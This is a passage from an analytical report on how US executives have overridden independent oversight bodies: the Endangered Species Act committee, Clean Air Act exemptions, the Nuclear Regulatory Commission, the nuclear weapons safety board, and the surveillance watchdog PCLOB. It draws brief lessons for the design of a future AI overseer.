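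In May 2025 the government's marine biologists concluded that Gulf drilling was likely to jeopardise the survival of the Rice's whale, mainly because ships hit the animals. They proposed a way to reduce collisions so that drilling could continue. Environmental groups sued because they thought the analysis was too lax, while Louisiana and the oil industry sued because they thought it was too strict.

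On 26 January 2026 the Interior Department, which regulates the drilling, contacted the Pentagon about the lawsuits. On 13 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the finding. According to the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, the Gulf produces 15 per cent of American crude oil, and a court that struck down the analysis would stop new approvals and endanger existing ones. The risk was real, since a judge had struck down the previous analysis in 2024, but he delayed the ruling's effect so that the agency could replace the analysis, and drilling never stopped.

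The finding therefore rested on a possible court ruling. Hegseth acknowledged that production faced no immediate halt, but wanted to "eliminate the threat of vacatur, rather than waiting to see if it materializes", in a passage quoted by the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. Earthjustice, a legal group challenging the exemption, points out that Gulf production was at a record high with the protections in place.

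The interior secretary chaired the committee's meeting on 31 March. Members read prepared statements, most said they had no discretion to refuse, and they voted unanimously for the exemption. It was the first ever sought or granted on security grounds. They also decided that they did not have to set conditions to protect the whale, because nobody had filed the application that would have triggered that duty.

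The courts have barely slowed the exemption, which has so far done what Hegseth wanted. Judge Rudolph Contreras refused to postpone the meeting, partly because he thought his court probably lacked jurisdiction. Two groups then challenged the exemption itself, while the committee maintained that only two appeals courts in the South could hear such cases. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit over the 2025 analysis as moot because of the exemption (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*).

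### Clean-air exemptions by email

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act limits toxic pollutants such as mercury and benzene. The president may exempt a plant for two years after finding both that the technology to comply is unavailable and that the exemption serves national security. No president had done so in the Act's 55-year history.

In March 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to ask for exemptions by email. Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* (2026), by a lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that is suing, lists what followed:

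- 71 coal-fired power plants, about a third of the industry
- 70 petrochemical plants, 20 of them added in July 2026
- nearly 45 per cent of the commercial plants that sterilise medical equipment
- every plant that processes taconite, a low-grade iron ore
- every coke plant, which bakes coal for steelmaking
- one of the country's two working copper smelters

By October 2026 the total was 202 facilities in 39 states and Puerto Rico, and about 3.3 million people lived within three miles of at least one of them (Lipton and Joselow, 2026, *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass*). Each proclamation declared in nearly identical words that the technology did not exist in a commercially viable form.

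The government's own experts had often found otherwise. Six weeks before the president exempted the coke plants, the EPA had concluded that they would have no significant immediate difficulty complying. For coal, NRDC's *Air Alliance Houston et al. v. Donald Trump et al* reports that the EPA admitted all but one plant could meet the new limits on arsenic and other toxic metals with equipment they already had. NRDC is a party to the case, but these are the agency's published findings, and they are hard to reconcile with the proclamations. Nobody seems to have checked the requests carefully either, since ProPublica found that one exemption went to a factory that does not appear to exist.

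The administration's legal defence is that courts cannot examine any of this. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Reply Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026) argues that the Act provides for no review of the president's findings, that the duty to report to Congress suggests Congress meant to supervise the exemptions itself, and that a "modest extension of time" restricts nobody's rights. The second argument is a reasonable reading of the statute, but in practice it leaves the exemptions in place unless Congress passes a law against them, which the president could veto.

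The coal case shows how delay can have the same effect as a legal victory. Environmental groups sued in June 2025. In September Judge Paul Friedman paused the case because the EPA expected to repeal the underlying rule, and in November he refused to restart it. The EPA reported its final action in February 2026, and the court stayed the case again in March. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump* showed no relief for the challengers as of July, more than a year after the first exemptions.

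### Why one kind of override is cheap

The clean-air exemptions are public and explicit in statute, and the president must report them to Congress, so publication cannot explain the difference. They nearly meet Paul Tucker's conditions for an acceptable override, but the public does not get an argument from the other side. An Australian treasurer who overrides the central bank has to publish the bank's objection. The EPA's contrary findings are scattered through separate rulemakings, and its head answers to the president, who can dismiss him.

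Time limits help less than they seem to. A British order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses vote for it, so the government must quickly win a public argument. The American exemption lasts two years without a vote. Lipton and Joselow describe how the administration used that time to appoint former industry lobbyists to the EPA, who then began weakening the rules permanently. The exempted companies may therefore never have to comply with the original rules.

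In all six laws the executive decides when to use the override. The central bank clauses compensate by involving someone else, such as a governor who must be consulted and may resign in protest, or a Parliament that must approve. The Endangered Species Act has a committee, but section 7(j) removes its discretion, and its members work for the same president as the defence secretary. Among other American security powers, the Atomic Energy Act's emergency power to suspend licences depends on a declaration by Congress, while export-control law leaves the judgement largely to the executive.

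Courts would probably give ministers wide latitude under the central bank clauses too. But under the American laws, judicial review is supposed to be the main check, since no legislature has to vote and no independent body has to consent. Judges do not always defer to security claims. Law360's *Feds' Wind Farm National Security Claim Faces Skepticism* reports that federal courts rejected the administration's security arguments for stopping offshore wind farms, and that some judges doubted its good faith. However, the owner of a stopped wind farm loses money every day and can say exactly how much. The recipient of an exemption has little reason to challenge it, and other people who might sue must first show that a pollutant threatens them.

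This difference in who is harmed probably matters most. If a chancellor ordered a cut in interest rates, every borrower and saver would know who had done it, and later inflation would be easy to blame on the order. But toxic air may cause a cancer that appears decades later, and doctors can almost never trace a single case to one plant. In April 2026 an exempted sterilising plant near Richmond, Virginia, leaked 580 pounds of ethylene oxide, a carcinogenic gas, when its permit allowed 400 pounds a year. Even then, nobody could identify anyone the leak had made ill.

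### Do markets do the work?

A sceptic could argue that governments leave central banks alone because investors would sell their bonds and currency if they interfered, not because of how the clauses are worded. The environmental laws have no such protection. If so, copying the Canadian clause into an AI statute would achieve little.

The history supports this only in part. Australia's clause went unused from 1959 to 1983, when the government controlled the exchange rate and much of the banking system and had less to fear from investors. But the bank generally did what the treasurer wanted in those years, so the clause was never tested. Turkey is more informative. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021, and the lira fell by as much as 15 per cent after the third dismissal. Fear of the markets did not stop him, and replacing a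 governor was easy because he could do it by decree overnight.

Canada offers a test case outside banking. Section 33 of its Charter of Rights, the "notwithstanding clause", lets a legislature override certain rights for five years at a time if it says so openly in a statute. Using the clause brings no penalty from bond markets, and provinces have used it repeatedly. Quebec used it in 2019 to ban religious symbols for many public employees, which was popular with its voters. Ontario used it in 2022 to stop a strike by school workers, but repealed the law within two weeks after unions threatened a much wider strike.

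So the sceptic is right that a written procedure does not restrain a government by itself. It makes the override visible, but someone must then be able to make the government regret using it. Investors can do that to a finance minister, and unions did it to Ontario, but residents near a chemical plant have mostly failed.

Overriding an AI overseer to release a model early would be more like the clean-air exemptions, because the developer would welcome it and the people at risk would not know who they were. A published objection from the overseer, as in Australia, would at least give critics something specific to cite. The British time limit would need changing. It lets the government act first and ask Parliament within 28 days, which is tolerable for an interest rate because the next order can reverse it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, Parliament cannot undo the release 28 days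 later, so the vote would have to come before it.

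## Nuclear safety regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission to 2026

An American company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the safety regulator, before it builds or runs a commercial nuclear reactor. The NRC can refuse, and an AI overseer would need this kind of power to act before harm occurs. For about fifty years presidents mostly interfered little with the NRC. In 2025 and 2026 President Trump changed its membership, staffing, deadlines and rules without asking Congress to amend the statute that created it.

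### One commission with three jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took nuclear technology away from the army and gave it to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC made the country's nuclear weapons and owned its reactors. Private companies could not own reactors, so the AEC had no industry to regulate.

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, partly because it feared that other countries would build nuclear power stations first. The AEC now had to encourage companies to build reactors and decide whether those reactors were safe, while continuing its weapons work. Combining these jobs was practical because almost everyone who understood reactors already worked for the AEC or its contractors. But it meant that commissioners often judged the safety of reactors they had spent years persuading electricity companies to order.

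### The emergency cooling hearings

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core with water before the fuel melts. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested this on a small model with an electrically heated core. Most of the emergency water ran out through the broken pipe before reaching the core.

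The model was crude, and AEC managers doubted they could learn much from it about a full-size reactor. They also had a queue of power stations waiting for licences. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim safety criteria that relied heavily on computer calculations, although two of its regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had advised that the calculations were not good enough.

Opponents led by the Union of Concerned Scientists contested the criteria, and the AEC held a public hearing from January 1972 to July 1973. Under cross-examination, people on the AEC's payroll contradicted the agency. Rosen and Colmar's objections became public. Researchers from the government laboratories in Idaho and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, testified that they did not trust the calculations, and one, Philip Rittenhouse, listed colleagues who agreed with him.

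The public had heard little of this before because the laboratories depended on AEC contracts, and the AEC managers who received their safety findings were also responsible for getting reactors built. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, later recalled that Chet Holifield, a powerful congressman who championed the AEC, had told him it might be time to leave nuclear energy if he was worried about reactor safety. Weinberg lost his post in 1973.

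No president had overridden the AEC's safety staff, but their own superiors could, mostly by keeping the staff's doubts secret within the agency without formally classifying them. The final criteria of December 1973 were somewhat stricter, lowering the maximum allowed temperature of the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Larger tests a few years later suggested that the emergency systems worked better than the calculations had predicted. The AEC's managers may therefore have been right about the equipment, but they could not have known it in 1971.

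### The split of 1974

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and gave licensing and safety to the NRC. A separate agency took over the weapons and reactor research, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. The hearings had damaged the AEC's reputation, but the 1973 oil embargo contributed at least as much to its abolition, because the government wanted an agency that could concentrate on new sources of energy.

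Five commissioners run the NRC for staggered five-year terms. The Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. Under the 1974 Act, the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

Separating regulation from promotion had some effect. In March 1979, while the Iranian revolution was driving up the price of oil, the NRC ordered five reactors to shut because of an error in the earthquake calculations for their pipes. The AEC probably would not have done that. Two weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Most of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the NRC had kept some of the AEC's promotional habits.

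### The exits left in the law

Congress never put every reactor under the NRC. The law contains two exemptions and an emergency power:

- *Military reactors.* The president can authorise the defence department to acquire reactors for military purposes, and these need no NRC licence. The navy's submarines have always run this way.
- *Energy Department reactors.* The department approves its own research reactors. A new demonstration reactor needs an NRC licence only if it feeds a utility's grid or operates to show that the design is suitable for commercial use.
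- *War and national emergency.* If Congress declares either, the NRC may suspend licences, take back nuclear material or order a plant to operate, where it judges this necessary for defence.

The emergency power is the hardest for a president to abuse, because Congress has to trigger it and the NRC decides how to use it. Trump declared the National Energy Emergency of January 2025 himself, so it did not activate this power. The exemptions are easier to abuse because they depend on a reactor's purpose, which is described by the same government that wants the reactor.

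### Four orders in one day

In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to send their significant draft rules to a White House office for review. The NRC had previously written its rules without that step. On 23 May he signed four more orders, all about nuclear power:

- *Order 14300* told the NRC to reorganise, cut staff and rewrite its regulations.
- *Order 14301* told the Energy Department to approve at least three new reactors outside its national laboratories, with the aim of starting them by 4 July 2026.
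- *Order 14299* called for a reactor at an army base by September 2028, and for reactors to power AI data centres at Energy Department sites.
- *Order 14302* dealt with fuel, workers and finance, and set a goal of ten large reactors under construction by 2030.

In Executive Order 14300, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), Trump calls abundant energy a vital security interest. He argues that nuclear power can free the country from dependence on rivals and supply industries such as AI, and he wants to quadruple nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* also cites the declared energy emergency and competition with hostile powers. Neither document identifies a case in which slow licensing delayed meeting a military need.

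The order works mainly by setting deadlines. The NRC must decide within 18 months on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on an application to continue operating an existing one. It may pause a deadline only if the applicant is at fault. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and Trump accused it of prolonging reviews to collect more, so the order caps the fees for each review. If the staff still have questions when the fees reach the cap, the NRC must cover the cost of answering them.

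This is a mild form of override by instruction. The NRC can still refuse a licence, and eighteen months is a reasonable time to review most designs. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, insisted in September 2026 that the staff would take longer where safety required it (Murphy 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). But the deadline has no exceptions for hard cases, so an official who needs more time has to defy the president to get it.

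The order also directed the NRC to reconsider the science behind its radiation rule. Regulators generally assume that any dose carries some risk, in proportion to its size, and that plants should keep doses as low as they reasonably can. Trump wrote that this assumption lacks a sound scientific basis. The US National Academies endorsed it in 2006, and the NRC rejected petitions to abandon it in 2021, though scientists disagree about very small doses, where any effect is too slight to measure. By September 2026 the NRC had proposed changing the rule.

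### Hanson's dismissal

Three weeks after the orders, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Biden-appointed commissioner whose term ran until 2029. On 13 June 2025 a White House personnel official told Hanson by email that his position had ended with immediate effect. NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reports that the email gave no reason. A spokeswoman said organisations are more effective "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". Hanson said Trump had fired him without cause. The 1974 Act forbade such dismissals, but the Supreme Court made them lawful in 2026.

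The NRC kept working after the dismissal and had five members again by May 2026, but the effect on those members is more important. Bradley Crowell, another Biden appointee, told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works that month that commissioners now had to think twice before they spoke "for fear of being fired", and that this affected the staff too (hearing transcript, *The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Proposed Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*, 2026). The central banker in Lohmann's model reasons the same way. After firing one commissioner, a president may be able to influence the others without firing them.

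### The reorganisation of 2026

Trump made Nieh chairman in January 2026. Nieh had worked at the NRC before running reactors for a utility. The commission approved the reorganisation that the order required, merging administrative jobs and removing layers of management. Crowell said the NRC had lost 510 employees in the sixteen months to May, including many of its most experienced, and hired 59. Senator Angela Alsobrooks put expected departures for the year at 14 to 15 per cent of staff, compared with a historical average of about 8 per cent.

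The NRC appears to have been starved of resources, but only partly on purpose. The order demanded staff cuts, and the proposed budget for 2027 was nearly $80 million lower than the previous one. But Nieh said that people who left had mentioned private-sector pay, long commutes and the lack of full-time remote work. Even Sheldon Whitehouse, the senator most critical of the White House at the hearing, thought the problem was partly a result of the NRC's own success, because a reviving industry was hiring its experts. Another commissioner, Douglas Weaver, said the NRC was trying to recruit about 80 people.

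The smaller staff have coped so far. Crowell said this was because applications were arriving more or less one at a time, and he doubted that would last.

The NRC also reduced its checks on operating plants. According to Senator Edward Markey, its new oversight programme cuts inspection hours by nearly half, and the budget cuts funding for its inspector general by 24 per cent. By the end of 2027, the NRC plans to stop running the mock attacks that test plants' guards and to let the plants' owners design and run them instead. Markey, who wrote the 2005 law requiring the NRC to conduct these exercises free of conflicts of interest, compared the change to letting students mark their own exams. Commissioner Matthew Marzano, a former reactor operator, agreed that the plan raised a conflict of interest under that law, but thought the NRC might find a lawful way to manage it.

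Senators had just as much trouble finding out who was directing the rewrite of the rules. A three-person steering committee managed the work, and one of its members was on loan from outside the NRC. No commissioner attended its meetings. Nieh called the arrangement ordinary project management and said that commissioners remained free to reject the committee's advice. The commissioners had also stopped publishing their votes on draft rules, which Nieh defended by saying the votes were part of the government's confidential deliberations. He agreed to give the senators a list of how each commissioner had voted.

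The hidden votes seem to be a more serious problem than the steering committee. Nieh said that White House reviewers mostly commented on costs and on how the NRC justified its rules, and that the technical substance was largely unchanged. He may well be right, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing what commissioners supported before the White House read the draft.

### Reactors without an NRC licence

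The boldest step moved reactors outside the NRC's authority without changing the agency's powers. Under Order 14301, the Department of Energy itself approved privately developed reactors. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0, at Idaho National Laboratory, was the first to reach criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, in June 2026. By early July, the Department of Energy (2026) had announced that a third reactor, Deployable Energy's Unity, had reached criticality, which met the president's target. A fourth, Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X, followed within days.

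This bypasses the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and its legality depends on the exemption for research. In the summer of 2025 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the energy secretary, Chris Wright, whether these were "demonstration reactors", according to the American Nuclear Society's *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025). The answer matters because a reactor that exists to demonstrate a commercial design needs an NRC licence. The administration treats the programme as research, but the energy department's announcement called Unity a demonstration reactor, and the NRC's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy* uses the same term for reactors that the department has authorised.

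The bypass also affects the NRC's own licensing, because companies mostly want to sell reactors and still need a commercial licence from the NRC to do so. Order 14300 required the NRC to create a fast route for designs that the energy or defence departments had tested, and not to revisit risks those departments had already addressed. The House Democrats also asked whether Wright had ordered an official, Adam Blake, to pass on a comment about a "rubber stamp".

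Under the rule that the NRC completed in October 2026, applicants may use the departments' data, but they must still show that they meet every NRC requirement and explain how the commercial plant differs from the tested one, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). At the May hearing, all five commissioners had promised to re-examine any issue that they thought another department had investigated too lightly. The NRC has so far kept more scrutiny than the president's order asked for, which suggests that it kept some independence. That independence will be tested harder when a company with a working reactor and a White House endorsement wants its licence quickly. Nieh told senators that the NRC was exploring how a reactor might pass directly from Energy Department approval to commercial operation.

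### Rewriting the rules

Order 14300 gave the NRC nine months to propose a complete revision of its regulations and eighteen months to finish it, but the work was too large for that schedule. The main proposal on reactor licensing, 553 pages long according to Patel (2026) in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, came out only in the summer of 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance counted eight proposals with comment periods in July and August alone (*NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*). The deadline for final rules passed on 23 November 2026, and Nieh had already said the work would continue well into 2027.

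Two changes from the autumn affect how bad news reaches the commissioners. The first is to hearings at which outsiders contest a licence. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that these hearings, which often took several years, will now mostly take about a year, and the simplest about six months. They will also begin while the staff are still reviewing the application. This saves time, but opponents may have to argue their case before they can read the staff's conclusions. The cooling hearings of 1972–73, which concerned a general rule rather than a single licence, took eighteen months to bring out what the AEC's own experts thought.

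The second change affects the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that had pressed the AEC about core meltdowns as early as 1966. The order required the NRC to shrink the panel to the legal minimum. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, reports that a rule issued in late 2026 ends the panel's compulsory review of licence renewals, and that 85 renewals will no longer need it. Although a renewal for a familiar type of reactor may not need a second panel of experts, reactors that run for sixty or eighty years will age in ways that nobody has yet observed.

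### Was the NRC too cautious?

Critics of the NRC, many of them outside the Trump administration, have a good case. Between 1954 and 1978 the government authorised 133 reactors that companies went on to complete. Of those authorised since, only two have entered commercial operation. Each reactor that nobody built left demand for coal or gas plants to meet. Pollution from those plants also kills people, and the NRC had no duty to count those deaths. This argument is less convincing from the Trump administration, which has exempted 71 coal-fired plants from limits on toxic emissions.

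The NRC was only one cause of the collapse in reactor orders. Utilities began cancelling orders in the 1970s as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly. In the 2010s the NRC licensed several reactors that companies then decided not to build, and the two reactors that a utility finished in Georgia cost more than twice the original estimate.

Specific cases provide better evidence of needless delay. Nieh recalled staff spending time on a ventilation system that had no bearing on a reactor's safety. In 2026 the NRC renewed the licence of the H.B. Robinson plant in South Carolina in under twelve months, nearly halving the time and cost that had been normal two years earlier. Either the old reviews included a lot of unnecessary work or the new one left something out, and nobody at the hearing suggested the latter.

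Congress had also asked for change before Trump took office. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed with large majorities from both parties, it told the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to limit the benefits of nuclear energy unnecessarily. The NRC rewrote its mission statement in January 2025, making its purpose to "enable" the safe use of nuclear technology. Congress had the authority to change the NRC's goal, did so openly, and left the agency in control of the means, so this was not an override.

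The Act makes Order 14300 easier to defend, but it also makes it less clear why Trump needed to go so far. TerraPower, which is developing a sodium-cooled reactor, received its construction permit in under eighteen months, nine months ahead of schedule. Whitehouse read out a remark by TerraPower's chief executive that the NRC had begun to improve four or five years earlier and was "no longer the big concern". This suggests that reform was working before the order, when the NRC had experienced staff and wrote its own rules.

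The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, concluded in September 2026 that Trump's orders had compromised the NRC's political independence. Nieh rejected this, telling Murphy that the NRC follows the administration's general policies and makes its own regulatory decisions. In Debelle and Fischer's terms, he was claiming that the NRC had kept its instrument independence. That is largely true of individual licences, where no one has shown that the White House dictated a result, but less true of deadlines, radiation limits and the number of inspectors, which are also instruments.

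### What is known about safety

No published evidence shows that the changes have made American reactors less safe, but it is too early to expect any. The NRC finished the first major reactor rule under Order 14300 in October 2026, and no company has run a commercial reactor under it. At least two of the Energy Department's reactors, Mark-0 and Aalo-X, had reached criticality only at zero power, producing almost no heat. Such a test confirms the physics of the core but gives little evidence of how the reactor would handle a broken pipe at full power, the problem that worried the engineers in Idaho.

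Serious accidents are also too rare to give early warning that oversight has weakened. Suppose, for illustration, that each of about 94 operating reactors has a one in 50,000 chance of core damage in a given year. The country would then expect one such accident about every 530 years. If weaker oversight made accidents ten times as likely, it would expect one every 53 years, but the chance of having none in the first two years would still be 96 per cent. A government could therefore make reactors much more dangerous and still reach the next election without an accident.

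The available evidence is therefore about conditions that tend to come before accidents. Experienced staff have left, inspectors will spend fewer hours at plants, and Marzano warned senators that schedule pressure might start to drive outcomes. These are reasons for concern, but they don't measure risk. Inspectors may have spent some of the lost hours on trivial matters, as Nieh believes. A fair test would compare equipment failures, near misses and repeated faults before and after the cuts, but the NRC may find fewer faults because it inspects less.

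### A board that can only recommend

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees the plants that make nuclear weapons, over which the NRC has no authority. Congress created the board in 1988 after reports of widespread contamination. It makes recommendations to the energy secretary but cannot license, fine or close a plant. The secretary may reject its recommendations, as the Energy Department did with a 2019 recommendation about protecting workers at a tritium plant in South Carolina.

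The board has nonetheless been left short of members. It should have five and needs three for a quorum, which it lost when its chair retired in January 2025. Another member left that October, leaving only Patricia Lee, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*. In November, the board's inspector general noted that the Senate had received no nominations (DNFSB OIG, 2025).

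In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) told Congress that the Department of Energy had not denied it any information in the previous six months. In the first half of 2026 the department explicitly refused eight of the board's requests, although the law requires "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the board considers necessary. Department officials also withdrew safety reports and schedules that the board's staff had received for years, sometimes without telling them, and a memorandum of 10 March claimed that the energy secretary could decide what lay within the board's jurisdiction.

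The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) complained in an April letter that some department officials had justified their silence by citing the board's lack of a quorum. The board lacked a quorum because the president had left seats empty. Lee replied that the duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum. Before he left, her predecessor had delegated some of the board's powers to its staff, so they could still demand reports from the department.

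The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board wanted to review the electrical testers used at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons. Technicians connect these testers to explosive devices, so a stray current could be disastrous. The Department of Energy paused its cooperation in March, and in July the board reported that it had been unable to do the review. The board called its problems with access the most significant in its history. They came while the department was increasing weapons production and rewriting its safety rules.

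Congress had dealt with a similar dispute after the Department of Energy restricted the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's access in 2018. It made the two agencies negotiate a written agreement, which they signed in 2022. The department was now ignoring parts of that agreement, which gave the board no penalty to impose. In late November 2026 the board still lacked full access to the nuclear weapons site in Nevada, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026).

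## A surveillance watchdog and a secret court: the PCLOB and the FISA Court

Two American bodies check whether the government's electronic surveillance stays within the law. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) can read secret files but can only give advice, much like the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA Court) can refuse to approve surveillance, but it depends on the government to tell it what the agencies are doing. President Trump disabled the board with a few emails in January 2025. He cannot dismiss the court's judges, who hold office for life. But an earlier president for years ran a large surveillance programme without the court's approval, and in 2026 the government kept one of the court's rulings secret after the legal deadline for releasing it.

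### The board's move out of the White House

Congress created the PCLOB in 2004, on the advice of the 9/11 Commission, and placed it inside the White House. Its members served at the president's pleasure. In 2007 White House staff made more than 200 changes to the board's first annual report, and one member, Lanny Davis, resigned. Congress responded that summer by making the board a separate agency with five members on staggered six-year terms. The Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party.

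The new law gave the board access to classified records on counterterrorism and let it interview officials across the government. The board still could not stop a programme or force an agency to follow its advice. Congress also deleted the sentence saying that members served at the president's pleasure but did not explicitly protect them from removal, which became important eighteen years later.

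The reform achieved nothing for several years. The old members' terms ended in January 2008, and the Senate confirmed no new ones until August 2012. The board had no full-time chairman until David Medine took the post in May 2013. A few days later, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), began leaking documents about the agency's surveillance.

### Two reports in 2014

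One of the documents Snowden leaked showed that the NSA was collecting records of nearly every phone call in the United States. The records included the phone numbers and the time and length of each call, but not what was said. The FISA Court had approved the collection since 2006 under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. More than a dozen of the court's judges had signed the orders, but none wrote a full legal justification until after the leak.

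In January 2014 the board concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. The majority found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to an investigation.

The collection continued for another 22 months. President Barack Obama had already promised changes, and a federal appeals court in New York ruled in May 2015 that the programme was unlawful. Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June. Congress let it lapse for a day and then passed a law that banned the bulk collection of phone records. The board had supplied much of the argument for the ban, but the leak created the pressure to act and the expiry date forced a vote.

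The board's second report, in July 2014, covered Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). This section lets intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American companies, without a court order for each person. When a foreign target writes to an American, the agencies get the American's messages too, and they may later search without a warrant for that American's name or email address in the collection.

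This time the board found the core of the programme lawful and valuable, but it worried about the searches for Americans. It recommended ten changes, and the agencies accepted most of them. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2018 without a general warrant rule, and supporters still quote the board's remark that the programme would be a "relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent".

The government could use the favourable report immediately, while the critical one had an effect only with the help of a leak, a court and a deadline. The same thing happened in 2023, when a three-to-two majority of the board recommended that the FISA Court approve the FBI's access to Americans' messages. In April 2024, the House of Representatives rejected a warrant rule on a tied vote. But Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures into law in RISAA, an act that also extended Section 702 for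 two years.

### The emails of January 2025

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, a White House official emailed the board's three Democrats and told them to resign within two days or lose their posts. None resigned, and Trump dismissed all three. One seat was already vacant, so the board had only one member left, the Republican Beth Williams, and no quorum.

The chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, had only days left in her term. The other two, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, alleging that the sole purpose of the dismissals was to "deny the Board a quorum" and keep Congress and the public uninformed (complaint quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*).

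Judge Reggie Walton, a former presiding judge of the FISA Court, ruled for them on 21 May. He found that Congress, by setting up the board as an independent body, had implied that its members could be removed only for cause. He declared the dismissals void.

Six weeks later an appeals court suspended his ruling. In the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), three judges reasoned that Congress must use very clear language to restrict the president's power of removal, and that this statute contained no such language. Courts had sometimes read such a restriction into a law, but only for officials who decide cases, whereas the PCLOB only analyses and advises. The judges also rejected the quorum argument, because the Supreme Court had recently let Trump remove members of other boards despite the same objection.

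The board could not make agencies obey, and this lack of binding power also weakened its members' claim to job security.

The appeal then waited for the Supreme Court, which held on 29 June 2026 that presidents may dismiss members of independent agencies at will (Law360, *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*). That ruling made the case much harder for LeBlanc and Felten, though they can still argue that a purely advisory body exercises no executive power for the president to control. The appeals court had apparently not decided by 13 November, when James urged it to side with them (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026).

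A win would come too late to restore the quorum by itself. Walton's order allowed Felten to serve until January 2026 at the latest, so only LeBlanc could return. With him and Williams, the board would have two members, and a quorum requires three.

Trump's dismissal of board members could have hurt American business, because the European Commission had relied partly on the PCLOB when it decided in 2023 that companies could send Europeans' personal data to the United States. A French politician challenged that decision, but the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025. The court assessed American oversight as it stood in 2023, before the dismissals, and the data transfers continued.

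### A report from a board of one

On 2 April 2026, less than three weeks before Section 702 was due to expire, the PCLOB published a favourable report on it. According to a footnote in the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), a board with a quorum had approved the project in December 2024 but never voted on the finished report. The staff issued it under a policy that the full board had adopted in October 2024 so that some work could continue without a quorum.

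The staff concluded that the country was safer with Section 702 and that the 2024 reforms were working. The FBI's searches for Americans had fallen from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. Of the FBI searches that officials reviewed from April to November 2024, 98.5 per cent complied with the rules. The staff also worried that agents were searching too little, because they were tired of audits and afraid of being punished for a mistake.

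Critics objected that the report came from a single-member board. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called it "a BethCLOB report" in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*. But the Justice Department's inspector general had also found that the FBI was no longer carrying out improper searches on the scale it once had, and the FISA Court had written in March 2025 that the bureau seemed to be improving.

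For part of 2024, the FBI used a filtering tool to find Americans' messages without counting, recording or auditing the searches. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants a warrant rule, says in *FISA Section 702* (2026) that nobody knows how many searches went uncounted. The 98.5 per cent figure therefore covers only searches that somebody could check. The report describes the tool as one the FBI had used in the past, but a week after its publication, newspapers reported that the FISA Court had found similar tools still in use.

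A five-member board might have missed this too. But in 2023 two Republican members dissented, and readers could compare their arguments with the majority's. In 2026 the board had only one member, so no one could dissent. The policy that let staff keep working also let them publish under the board's name after the president had removed every member likely to disagree.

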